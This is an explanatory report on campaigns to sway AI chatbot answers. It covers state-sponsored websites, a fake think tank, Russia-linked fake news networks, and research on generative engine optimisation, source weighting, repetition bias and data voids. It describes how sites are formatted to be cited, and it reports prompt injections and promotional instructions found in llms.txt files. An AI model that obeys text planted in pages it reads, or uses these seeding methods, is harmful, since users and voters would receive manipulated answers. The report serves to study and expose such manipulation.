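The first journalists to test whether chatbots cited the sites found no citations. Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the sites, and the Washington Examiner tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the sites, but declined to share any data.

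Drop Site had more success in July, when it asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether it was beneficial for the United States to enhance military cooperation with Israel. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its first source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because Axios and the Examiner had not tested Perplexity or Copilot. The sites could have been visible to some chatbots but not others all along.

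Drop Site then asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. Its article *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini pointed out that the site had a sponsor, while Perplexity and Copilot didn't. A line at the bottom of the page discloses the sponsor, and all five could have read it. Perplexity spokesperson Beejoli Shah responded that the product gives people citations and links so they can read the original text and draw their own conclusions, according to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026). To learn about the sponsor this way, a user would have to open the link and scroll to the end.

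Drop Site's tests support the claim that some chatbots can pick up these sites and present them without naming Israel. They do not establish its broader conclusion, that the campaign was working and tens of millions of Americans were increasingly likely to get manipulated answers, because the question about military cooperation closely matched Allyvia's subject and the Paxpoint question named the site. Estimating how many users are affected would require asking many ordinary questions and counting the citations. Drop Site and the Guardian also found the sites in Common Crawl, a public archive that AI companies use for training data, but a page in the archive has not necessarily changed any model.

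Much of the reporting relies on the Quincy Institute. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher there, co-wrote the investigation into the subcontractors and is the Guardian's main expert, and the institute carries the Drop Site article on its website. The institute campaigns against the kind of military ties that Allyvia promotes, so it has a reason to present the operation as both sinister and effective. The information about contracts and payments is still reliable because anyone can check the filings, but the claims about effectiveness need more caution. The conservative Washington Examiner, which has no such stake, read the same filings and described the same scheme.

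Parscale confirmed to the Examiner that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots, but rejected the term "foreign influence campaign". "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the newspaper, saying his filings had disclosed it all. He said the sites corrected false Iranian claims, and that putting accurate information into AI systems was "ethical and critical".

His client seems less satisfied. Israeli officials complained about Parscale's results in July, according to Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026). One official had expected him to improve matters and said they had only got worse. Axios reported that 60 per cent of Americans held an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. That rise doesn't show that the websites failed to reach chatbots, because a few citations in Perplexity could hardly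 have outweighed the news of two wars.

### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 a second contractor for Israel, the New York production company Piro, tried the same idea with more text. It set up the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank but has no address, no named staff and apparently no legal existence. The Guardian counted 124 reports published between 6 and 14 August, totalling more than 560,000 words. All but one of the headlines open with a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?"

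The reports cite UN agencies, the World Bank and Amnesty International, and are more careful than Parscale's sites. Some even contradict the Israeli government. One calls the theory that foreign money explains antisemitism at universities "weak and full of exceptions", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). Their slant shows in what they repeat. Twenty reports answer accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court has ruled on them, and 55 attribute casualty or aid figures to "a party to the events". One study of antisemitic Facebook comments in Britain, France and Germany appears 454 times, even in reports on land registration. A chatbot that drew on several of these reports might tell a user, in a neutral tone, that hardly anything about Gaza is certain.

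404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that Piro invoiced Havas for a total of $1 million. Piro put the required notice at the foot of every page, but the institute's funding page at first stated that the institute had no outside money. The current version mentions the earlier statement and says it "was true when it was written". Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, says the firm's job was to put accurate, sourced facts on the record.

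Publicity changed how at least one chatbot treated the institute. When the Guardian asked ChatGPT for the institute's new research, the answer included links to four reports but also a warning about a controversy over the institute's funding. The institute's site had published nothing new since the first news stories about it. *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) reported, however, that by 22 September Israel was paying for another site, IsraelFact.com, which had published at least 119 articles in a month under similar headlines. Its disclaimer is much plainer and reads, "Israel pays for this site."

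### CopyCop

Russian operations do not file contracts in Washington. CopyCop, the Russia-linked network, has launched its roughly 300 fake websites since early 2025, according to *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, a report by Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on such threats. The report describes sites that pose as local news outlets, political parties and fact-checkers in North America, Europe and parts of Africa. Their main purpose is to weaken Western support for Ukraine, but they also exploit local divisions. In Canada, for instance, they promoted independence for Alberta.

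Unlike most of the Israeli material, the stories are often invented. They have included forged documents about Ukrainian officials misusing aid and fake videos accusing Armenian officials of abuse. The operators mix invented claims with real details and use language models to write the articles. Some articles still contain the model's remarks to its user, such as a note that "this rewrite aims to provide" a short, clear version of the original. These remarks are strong evidence that a machine rewrote an existing article, but they do not show who instructed it to do so.

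The evidence for a Russian sponsor is that the operators trained their models further on Russian state media, the stories follow the Kremlin's interests, and established pro-Russian channels spread them. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, names John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive, as the leader of the network and says the Kremlin supports it. The summary identifies the models as uncensored versions of Llama 3, which Meta released for anyone to download.

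CopyCop runs these models on its own machines, so no AI company can read its instructions or close its account. Promoters of another Russia-linked operation, the International Burke Institute, instead used ChatGPT to write social media posts and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI could see those requests, and it banned the accounts in August 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. The institute poses as an Israel-based research body, and its website lists experts who had never heard of it, according to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. It has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings, and its website stayed online.

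Recorded Future calls CopyCop's output a deliberate attempt to poison the sources that AI systems use. Its volume of thousands of stories a day is consistent with that. But CopyCop's operators also have their stories promoted on Telegram and YouTube and by the operators of the Pravda network, a set of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. This would be unnecessary if chatbots were the only audience. CopyCop's operators may want to spread their stories as widely as possible, including through chatbots.

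### The Talarico video

Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one operation. In October 2026, researchers attributed the fake video about James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, to Storm-1516. The video appeared on X the day after early voting began in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that more than 850,000 people saw it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

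The next morning NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) repeated the false claim. The video had appeared less than 24 hours earlier, so the tools almost certainly did not learn the claim in training.

Given the wording of NewsGuard's question, a bare "yes" would have been literally correct, since someone had just accused Talarico, but badly misleading, since the accusation was made in a fake video. A good answer would have explained that the accusation came from an anonymous account and that nobody had confirmed it. The AI Overview instead repeated the claim and cited pages that didn't mention the matter, so a voter who checked the links would have found neither support nor a correction.

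The tools may have failed because, until reporters looked into the video, nearly everything online about the accusation came from people spreading it. Researchers call this lack of good pages on a question a data void. The Council on Foreign Relations considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. The video was made for people on X, who watched it in large numbers, and reaching chatbots may have been an added benefit.

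The case for a Russian origin rests on analysis by Graphika, a company that studies social networks, and other independent researchers, who connected the video to Storm-1516. That group has a long record of fake whistleblower videos, and in 2024 it spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Another group could copy that method, so the resemblance alone would be weak evidence. The attribution is more convincing because several teams agree on it, but it is still less certain than Israel's sponsorship of Allyvia, which Parscale signed for.

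### Disclosure, cost and aim

The public knows about the work of Israel's contractors largely because they obeyed a disclosure law. The law requires a notice on the page, but nothing requires a chatbot to pass that notice on. For a Perplexity user who saw only "Yes" and a link, Allyvia's sponsor was about as hidden as CopyCop's. Disclosure did help the chatbots that picked it up, and it gave reporters a trail to follow, while a Russian site that claims to be a local newspaper provides neither benefit.

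The costs are hard to compare. Israel's $46.5 million is more than three times what political groups spent on the Metric Media network in 2021 and 2022, but it also covers text messages, advertising and consultants. The $1 million for Piro is a better guide to the price of a seeding project, though it probably also covers much besides the articles. No budget for CopyCop is public, but with free models and cheap domains, 300 sites may not cost much. High spending hasn't produced a large audience. The Talarico video had nearly a hundred times as many views in a day as the most popular Allies for Peace video had when Poulson checked.

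The cases differ most in their aims. Israel wanted Americans to think better of it, and any effect on the midterms would have been indirect, through voters who care about Gaza or Iran. CopyCop mostly works against Ukraine, though it has also targeted elections, including Germany's in 2025. The Talarico video attacked one candidate, was timed for the start of voting, and reached chatbots without a purpose-built website.

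## How the pages are produced and formatted for machines

The operator of the 37 sites promoting Democrats prepared them for chatbots in ways most human visitors would never notice. Suppose a candidate named Ellen Marsh has a housing plan. An article about it written for people might have the headline "Marsh takes on the landlords" and open with a tenant's story. A page written for chatbots might instead have the heading "Which candidate in Millbrook cares about housing costs?" and begin, "Ellen Marsh is the stronger choice for Millbrook voters who care about housing costs." Every paragraph on that page would repeat Marsh's full name and the town, because a chatbot may use one paragraph without the rest.

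Bot Mutiny, summarising Huo's report for NPR, describes several features of the network that suit machines. The operator posted articles in batches and formatted many as questions and answers. The Kalamazoo Beacon's source code labels its articles "news articles". The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, and each has an llms.txt file that lists its articles in plain text. Plenty of honest websites share these features. Only the question-and-answer text is backed by good evidence, and its benefit seems to come from the wording, not the layout.

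### Questions, answers and labels

Consultants often advise publishers to add a block of frequently asked questions (an FAQ) to their pages so that AI systems will cite them more. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, tested this advice on 468,037 citations that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave over 90 days, mostly in answers about home internet service. Pages with an FAQ block had 18 per cent more citations than pages without one, but FAQ blocks are most common on websites that chatbots cite heavily for other reasons. When Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, the difference disappeared.

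Within a website, pages with a paragraph closer in meaning to the questions still had about 15 per cent more citations for each standard deviation of closeness (roughly, the typical gap between a page and the average). Pages with a closely matching title had 14 per cent more. For ChatGPT alone, the paragraph helped but the title did not. Chen and Koudas attribute this to ChatGPT rewriting each question into its own search terms.

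These are correlations from commercial questions, and Chen and Koudas used small models through the companies' programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the chatbots voters use. Still, the finding is consistent with the hundreds of near-identical "stronger choice" statements on the 37 sites. A chatbot is also more likely to cite a page for questions that the page closely matches, so an operator has a reason to write a separate passage for each issue, such as housing or taxes. Posting in batches is a quick way to cover them all. It is less clear whether volume itself helps, and *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's web search, cautions that its results do not imply that publishing more pages makes citation more likely.

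The "news articles" label is in the source code, the text from which a browser builds the visible page. Websites commonly use a shared vocabulary called schema.org to mark a page as a recipe, a product or a news article so that search engines can identify it. Bot Mutiny does not say which vocabulary the Beacon uses, but schema.org is the most likely one. In Chen and Koudas's data, pages with schema.org markup had more citations than pages without it when compared across websites, but again not when compared within the same website.

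That test covered markup of any type. It doesn't show whether a chatbot is more likely to treat a campaign page as journalism if the code labels it news, which is what matters for the Beacon. Real newspapers use the same label, so it is a warning sign only on a site that isn't a news outlet. On the Beacon, the label repeats the site's false claim to be a news outlet in code that few voters would look at.

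### Permission for crawlers

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. Anyone can read the file by adding "/robots.txt" to the site's address. Compliance is voluntary, but a crawler that follows the convention will skip disallowed pages and may visit the rest. A site with no robots.txt is therefore as open to AI crawlers as one whose file lists twenty of them by name and allows each one.

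The long list on the 37 sites probably has little technical effect, except to override a more general ban. It is better evidence of what the operator wanted, but website software or an AI coding tool might add such a list without anyone asking for it.

Leaving a site open to AI crawlers could also help it indirectly. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) describes news publishers that use robots.txt to keep AI companies out. If the real newspapers in a district do this and an imitation doesn't, a chatbot has fewer good pages to choose from. This is plausible, but the evidence on the 37 sites doesn't test it. Ordinary campaigns get the same advice that the network's operator seems to have followed. *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, an article in Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine for political consultants, tells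 campaigns to stop blocking bots and "build machine readable pages". The article shows what the industry believes but doesn't show that the method works.

### Are llms.txt files rare or suspicious?

The similarly named llms.txt is newer and much less established. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed it in September 2024 as a short guide to a website for language models, with a title, a summary and an annotated list of important pages. It cannot allow or forbid anything. Alisha Ukani, a researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites do not have one, which could make the 37 files look like a sign of manipulation.

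The best evidence on how common llms.txt files are comes from Common Crawl, the nonprofit that runs the public web archive in which reporters found Israel's sites. In July 2026 it requested the file from millions of websites. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examines the 584,107 non-empty files it received, including some of a longer variant. About 12 per cent of the sampled addresses for the standard file returned a text file. Ukani is right that most sites lack one, but with roughly one site in eight having it, the file isn't very unusual.

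Other estimates range from under 0.005 per cent of all websites, by the search analytics firm Sistrix, to 28 per cent of 137,210 domains, by its competitor Ahrefs. The two firms looked at very different sets of sites. Common Crawl's sample leaves out sites that its crawler couldn't reach, so its figure may not hold for the whole web either.

Many site owners may not know they have an llms.txt file. Templates produced 68 per cent of the files in the collection, and one company, the website builder Wix, accounted for 41 per cent. About half of the files had the full structure that Howard's specification describes. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, the longer report on the same data, puts the share at 54 per cent for files apparently written by people and 48 per cent for templated ones, so having the full structure does not indicate that a person wrote the file. Only a third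 of all files had notes explaining any of their links, although providing such notes was much of the proposal's purpose.

Common Crawl also looked for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make a language model obey the text's author instead of its user. A keyword search flagged ten serious cases, and researchers who read them found that four were genuine. Those four included a security researcher's labelled trap and a demand that the model bark like a dog. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the owner's product. The search could have missed instructions in unusual wording, and the crawl took place two months before the 37 sites existed. Still, the results suggest that this type of file is mostly harmless. NPR found plain lists of articles on the 37 sites, which is how the file is meant to be used.

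There is little evidence that the llms.txt file attracts chatbots. According to Common Crawl's summary of earlier studies, the search analytics firm Ahrefs found that 97 per cent of the llms.txt files in its sample had received no requests. Semrush, a similar firm, monitored one site's logs for two months and saw no visits from the main AI crawlers.

The files could be more useful to investigators. Common Crawl looked for templates by removing each file's title, summary, links and numbers and comparing the text that was left. If two sites' files have the same unusual text left, the sites probably share software, and perhaps an operator. Text that appears on many sites doesn't indicate a shared operator, since 118,002 files from Wix sites were identical after this removal.

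### The founding study of GEO

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing and structuring pages so that AI systems are more likely to use them. The term comes from Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 questions and took the top five Google results for each. A language model rewrote one of the five pages in a particular way, for instance by adding quotations. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, then answered the question from all five pages, with citations. They reported results for a test set of 1,000 questions.

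They measured how much of the answer relied on the rewritten page, with extra weight for early sentences, which people are more likely to read. For a page $c$ in an answer of $n$ sentences, the score is

$$\text{visibility}(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \text{ citing } c} \text{words}(s)\, e^{-\text{pos}(s)/n}}{\sum_{\text{all } s} \text{words}(s)}$$

where $\text{pos}(s)$ is the sentence's place in the answer. In a ten-sentence answer, a 20-word sentence counts as about 18 words if it comes first and about 7 if it comes last. Aggarwal and colleagues then scaled the scores so that the pages in each answer add up to 100, which gives five equally visible pages 20 each.

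| Change to the page | Visibility | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| More fluent prose | 24.7 | +28% |
| Added references to sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Repeated keywords | 17.7 | −8% |

Quotations also worked best in a smaller test on Perplexity, raising visibility by about a fifth. Two other results might interest a political operator, since statistics helped most on questions about law and government, and obscure pages gained more than prominent ones. When references were added to all five pages, the page that Google ranked fifth more than doubled its visibility, while the top page lost 30 per cent.

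The experiment started with pages that Google had already found, so it couldn't show whether a rewritten page would turn up in a search. It also rewarded statistics whether or not they were true.

### Later tests of GEO

Newer studies have mostly failed to reproduce these gains with simple edits. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2025) tested nine editing methods in six subject areas with GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model. The model cited the edited page earlier in its answer, by a statistically significant margin, in only three of the 54 combinations, all for shop products or video games. No method produced a significant gain for news, debates or general web questions, or in any area with Claude 3.5 Haiku. One method, inspired by llms.txt, placed a summary at the top of the page and made no difference for news. Moving an unedited page to the top of the model's input had a far larger effect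 than any rewriting.

Puerto and colleagues argue that their results don't contradict the founding study, because it counted words and they measured the order of citations. This explains only part of the gap, because the scores in the table already favour early sentences and still rose. The whole field lacks a common measure. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, found at least nine different quantities that researchers call "visibility".

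*Scoring Without the Engine* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) provides the most direct refutation. Bajemon and Rochet retested adding quotations, statistics and references on ten families of newer models. To control for page length, they also tested adding the same amount of neutral text. None of the three edits affected citations in any family. Bajemon and Rochet work for a GEO firm, so the finding runs against their apparent interest, though their paper also presents its own page-scoring method.

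Software that keeps adjusting a page may increase its visibility more than a fixed edit does. In *From Experience to Skill* (2026), pages rewritten by a team of AI agents scored 4.52 for visibility on GPT-5.2, compared with 1.33 for the best simple edit. *AgenticGEO* (2026) also reports that its adaptive system beat fixed rules, by a smaller margin. In both studies, the researchers tested systems they had designed themselves.

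In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) then tested AgenticGEO and four other methods on real websites. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of a product for each, with the same specifications and almost the same price. One version kept its original text, and each of the other five used text from a different GEO method. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to read the pages and rank them. By chance, each version would come first about 17 per cent of the time, but AgenticGEO's came first for only 4 per cent of the brands on ChatGPT and 9 per cent on Gemini.

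A method called CORE did much better, coming first for 66 to 76 per cent of the brands. CORE repeatedly revises a text based on how models rank it, and in this case it had used ChatGPT's own rankings. But any two of the chatbots agreed on the best product for only about half to two-thirds of the brands, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, ranked CORE's version last on average. Like the earlier studies, this one did not test whether chatbots would find the pages, because Kong and colleagues gave them the addresses to read. Nobody has reported anything as elaborate as CORE on the 37 sites.

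The same experiment shows how GEO can add false claims to a slanted page. The instructions for adding statistics allowed hypothetical figures, and an automated check flagged all 80 of the resulting product descriptions for numbers that the specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". A campaign that used the same instructions on a candidate's record could publish invented numbers about crime or taxes without intending to.

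Text that answers one narrow question after another and always favours the same person is a better clue that a page was written for machines than quotations or statistics, especially on a site that covers nothing else. Quotations and statistics are poor clues because good journalism is full of both.

### The falling cost of a page

AutoBait, the advertising network of more than 200 sites that DoubleVerify uncovered, used templated prompts to generate its articles. With such prompts, someone writes the instructions once and a program adds a new topic each time it sends them to a language model, so each additional site takes almost no extra work. Axios reports that each article page cost less than $2.25 to generate.

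The instructions also show that AutoBait's operators wanted people to stop scrolling and look at advertisements. They told the model to put the most shocking points first, "inject real emotion" into every paragraph and make pictures that looked like casual phone photographs. An operator who wants to target chatbots can use the same system and change the prompt to ask for plain answers about a candidate instead of fear and anger.

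At AutoBait's price, the 460 pages that VisionHeight had linked together by the time of Johnson's report would cost about $1,000. A writer charging $50 an article would cost $23,000. The network's actual cost is unknown and could be lower, since text is cheaper to produce without AutoBait's realistic photographs. AutoBait's operators covered their sites in advertising banners to recover their costs, but a political operator can treat $1,000 as a campaign expense and run no ads.

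Some of AutoBait's savings came from buying domains whose owners had let them lapse, including one that had belonged to a financial blogger who died. Its operators took over the traffic and history that the previous owners had built. People who revive the names of defunct newspapers benefit in much the same way.

DoubleVerify has a commercial reason to stress the size of the threat. Its AI SlopStopper blocks such sites for advertisers, according to the trade publication Mediaweek. But other evidence also suggests that one person can now do what used to take a company. The newsletter Local News Industry Pulse, citing Nieman Lab, describes one person who runs AI-generated local newsletters for 355 American towns and cities, with testimonials from the same avatars in dozens of places.

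### Evidence that a machine wrote the text

VisionHeight suspects that the operator of the 37 sites used AI, because so many articles appeared in batches in September and October. This is reasonable but weak evidence, because a few people could have written hundreds of short pages over the summer and uploaded them together.

The near-identical sentences show that the writer used a template, but a template doesn't require a language model. Metric Media was automating articles years before ChatGPT existed. A few lines of code could insert a name and an issue into "Candidate X is the stronger choice". AI is still the most likely explanation for the longer articles because it is so cheap, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

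Leftover instructions, like those in AutoBait's code, are much stronger evidence. Common Crawl found 287 llms.txt files with a citation marker that ChatGPT leaves when someone copies its answer from a browser. The marker is hard to explain unless the text came from ChatGPT, although a person may have written or edited the rest of the file. An unfilled blank such as "[Insert company name]" is more ambiguous, since people also forget to complete ordinary templates.

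An operator can delete a stray marker in seconds, so the absence of markers on a page proves nothing. Investigators will therefore tend to catch careless operators, and counts based on visible markers will be too low. A marker also doesn't show whether a page is accurate or, as with CopyCop, who is behind it.

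## How a chatbot's web search picks up a new site

When a user asks a chatbot a question, software determines within a few seconds whether to search the web, what to search for, which index to use, how to rank the results, which passages to read, what to write and which links to show. A site that was unknown a month earlier can enter the process at several of these steps. OpenAI and Google describe the process in outline but keep the details of their ranking private, so outsiders often have to guess why a particular site appeared.

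### From question to search results

Given the user's message and the conversation so far, a chatbot either answers from its training or runs a search. Without a search, a new site has almost no way to reach the answer. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also turn on search themselves. Google also limits when its AI Overviews appear. Its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says they may not appear for breaking stories, where up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical.

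The chatbot then turns the question into search queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, and ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reviewing the results, it may send narrower queries. It can also use the person's approximate location and facts saved from earlier conversations, so two voters who type the same words may trigger different searches. In Google's version, which it calls "query fan-out", the model sends several related queries at once.

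This rewriting helps sites with very specific pages. A Millbrook voter who asks "Who's better on rent?" might set off a search for "Millbrook House candidates housing costs 2026" and then, once the results supply a name, "Ellen Marsh housing plan". Very few pages match that last query, compared with the thousands that could match the original question. An operator can't see these queries but can guess them and publish something for each, as the 37 sites did with their "stronger choice" statements. Google warns that its spam policy prohibits making separate content for every variation of a search mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

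The queries go to an index, a stored collection of pages that crawlers have copied, and the index returns matching pages. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, that ChatGPT used outside search providers and material directly from partners, and that any website could choose to appear. According to the current help page, a site must let OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, visit, and its hosting company must let the crawler's traffic through. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's ordinary search index and eligible to appear there with a text extract. The site must also be included in those features through Search Console, a tool for website owners.

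None of these technical conditions concerns who owns a site, who pays for it or how long it has existed. An anonymous operator can meet them as easily as a newspaper can, though meeting them doesn't guarantee that a chatbot's search will pick up the site.

### Ranking six pages about Ellen Marsh

The search system ranks the matching pages, which matters because the chatbot will read only a few of them. Suppose a voter asks, "What is Ellen Marsh's position on housing costs?" Marsh is the fictional House candidate whose consultant secretly pays for the Millbrook Ledger, an imitation newspaper, and also runs an opinion site, the Millbrook Voter Report. Bot Mutiny notes that in the real network, each of the ten House candidates with an imitation news outlet also had a second site, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for that candidate.

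A simple search system might look for five words: Marsh, Millbrook, housing, costs and position. A page gets one point for each of these words in its title and one for each in its opening paragraph, for a maximum relevance score of ten. The system can also give each site a reputation score from zero to ten, based on its age and how many established sites link to it. The numbers here are invented.

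| Page | Title | Relevance | Reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millbrook Ledger | Ellen Marsh's position on housing costs in Millbrook | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Millbrook Voter Report | Ellen Marsh's position on housing costs | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Marsh's campaign website | Housing: Marsh for Congress | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Valley Courier, a real newspaper | Candidates clash over rent at Millbrook forum | 1 + 4 = 5 | 9 | 14 |
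| Nonprofit voter guide | Who is running in Millbrook? | 1 + 3 = 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Town council minutes | Minutes of the March meeting | 0 + 3 = 3 | 8 | 11 |

If the system ranks by relevance alone, a chatbot that reads the top three pages will read the Ledger, the Voter Report and the campaign's website. All three come from Marsh's side, but the first two don't disclose it. The answer may be accurate, but the voter gets Marsh's account of her own plan with links to what look like two independent publications.

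When the system adds reputation to its ranking, the top three become the Courier, the voter guide and the campaign's website. The Ledger drops from first place to fifth, although the text of the pages is the same.

The result also depends on how much reputation counts. With a weight $w$, the total is

$$\text{score} = \text{relevance} + w \times \text{reputation}$$

The table uses $w = 1$. At $w = 0.5$, the Ledger comes first with 10 points, ahead of the Courier with 9.5, and it drops out of the top three only when $w$ rises above two-thirds. Outsiders can't see such weights in a real system, and a company can change them at any time. A site may therefore appear in a chatbot's answers one week and disappear the next, even if its owner changes nothing.

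Real search systems do more than count matching words. Google tells website owners that its systems recognise synonyms and general meaning, so a page need not repeat the searcher's words. It also says that its search does not use llms.txt files. But even a perfect measure of relevance would show only how well a page fits the question, not who is behind it.

### Choosing what to read

The chatbot next picks pages from the ranked list and extracts text from them. LLMrefs, which makes search optimisation tools, has used its own tests to infer how ChatGPT does this. It concluded that the search tool receives each result's address, title, description, rank and publication date, chooses the pages that seem most relevant, and tries to open them. The tool can't read pages that block it, return an error or take too long to load. For the others, it produces a summary or a snippet of about 200 characters.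 These details are tentative, as LLMrefs concedes that only OpenAI knows how the tool works.

If LLMrefs is right, the site's owner supplies everything the tool receives when it chooses a result, except the rank. The owner can write a title that fits the question exactly and set the publication date.

Short extracts could also easily leave out a sponsor's notice at the bottom of a page, like those on Israel's sites. That may be why Perplexity and Copilot didn't mention the sponsor when Drop Site asked about Paxpoint, though nobody has published the text that either system received.

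### How models weigh their sources

The language model receives the question and the selected text, and writes an answer. If the pages disagree, the answer may follow one of them or report the conflict. In 2024, Wan and colleagues studied what kinds of evidence sway a model's answer. They looked at a text's relevance and style but not its source, according to *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026). Other early studies the paper reviews found that models tend to follow information that appears often, agrees with their training or comes from another language model. An operator who fills several sites with AI-written text could benefit from at least the first and last of these tendencies.

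Schuster and colleagues tested how the source of a claim affects a model's choice between conflicting answers. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations, and the tables in each pair conflicted on one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed the tables to invented government offices, newspapers, named individuals or social media accounts, and measured how much this changed the probability that a model would choose each answer. Because the sources were invented, the models had no information about them beyond their names.

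All 13 models in the test gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Eleven favoured both governments and newspapers over both kinds of individual, and governments ranked highest overall. The newspapers' names, such as "Melvidra News Press", followed a common American pattern but used a fictional place. The Kalamazoo Beacon's name follows the same pattern. The test newspapers had no reporters and no record of accuracy, so a plausible name was enough to give them an advantage. Most of the models also slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as its subject.

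Repetition could influence the models more than the source did. When two separate tables from two social media accounts contradicted one from a government office, every model favoured the social media version, and the repetition shifted the models' preferences by an average of 34 percentage points. The shift was nearly as large, at 30 points, when a single account repeated itself, but only 6 points when the two accounts shared one table. The models were therefore responding mainly to seeing the same text twice, not to the number of sources. In the Marsh example, the Ledger and the Voter Report could have this effect by showing the model the same claim twice.

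Schuster and colleagues told the models to judge the sources' credibility and ignore repetition. These instructions weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original preferences. Further training of one small model, combined with an instruction about credibility, reduced its repetition bias by up to 79 per cent.

The experiment was much simpler than a real search. The models picked an answer without reasoning or writing anything, and they were smaller and older than those behind the main chatbots of 2026. The conflicts were about plain facts, whereas a question like "Who is better on housing?" calls for a judgement. A chatbot can also decline to choose, but most of the models rarely did so when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". One exception was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which gave that option an average probability of 59 per cent when the tables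 had no sources.

A model may have learned the reputations of real news outlets in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models' preferences for particular sources sometimes completely overrode the content. These preferences varied between models and with how the source appeared, and simple instructions often failed to remove them. Khan and colleagues did not establish the cause. If familiarity is part of it, a month-old site should be at a disadvantage against Reuters, but only in races that Reuters covers.

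Political leaning may also matter. Schuster and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues (2025), who found that political bias in source selection strongly influenced which news articles models cited.

Finally, the chatbot attaches links to its answer. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. In an experiment described in *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models cited English documents more accurately than those in other languages, even though all the documents were relevant to the question. A document's position in the model's input also affected accuracy. An unknown site may therefore get a link partly because of where its text appears in that input.

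### Data voids and local races

A reputation score can favour the Valley Courier only if the Courier has covered the race. Data voids are questions on which the web has few good pages, so a search system has little to choose from. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by an editor at NewsGuard, contrasts two stories from the war in Ukraine. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered in many languages, all but China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several chatbots repeated a story that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before Russian state media spread the story, the name had been linked only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so a search for it would have found little else. Inventing a person is an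 easy way to create a data void, because reporters have had no reason to write about them.

Voids can also occur in particular languages. Sadeghi reports that chatbots did worse on news questions in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Sadeghi also reports that other testers found chatbots especially likely to cite the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in languages with fewer reliable sources online, such as Finnish and Gaelic.

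Obscure companies have the same problem as obscure people. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how a ProPublica reporter was finishing a story when Google's AI answers and a real company's fictional website seemed to show that the reporting had missed something major. The phone numbers online for what looked like a multinational oil storage business matched those of a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and a doctor's office, but few voters would investigate a candidate's website that closely.

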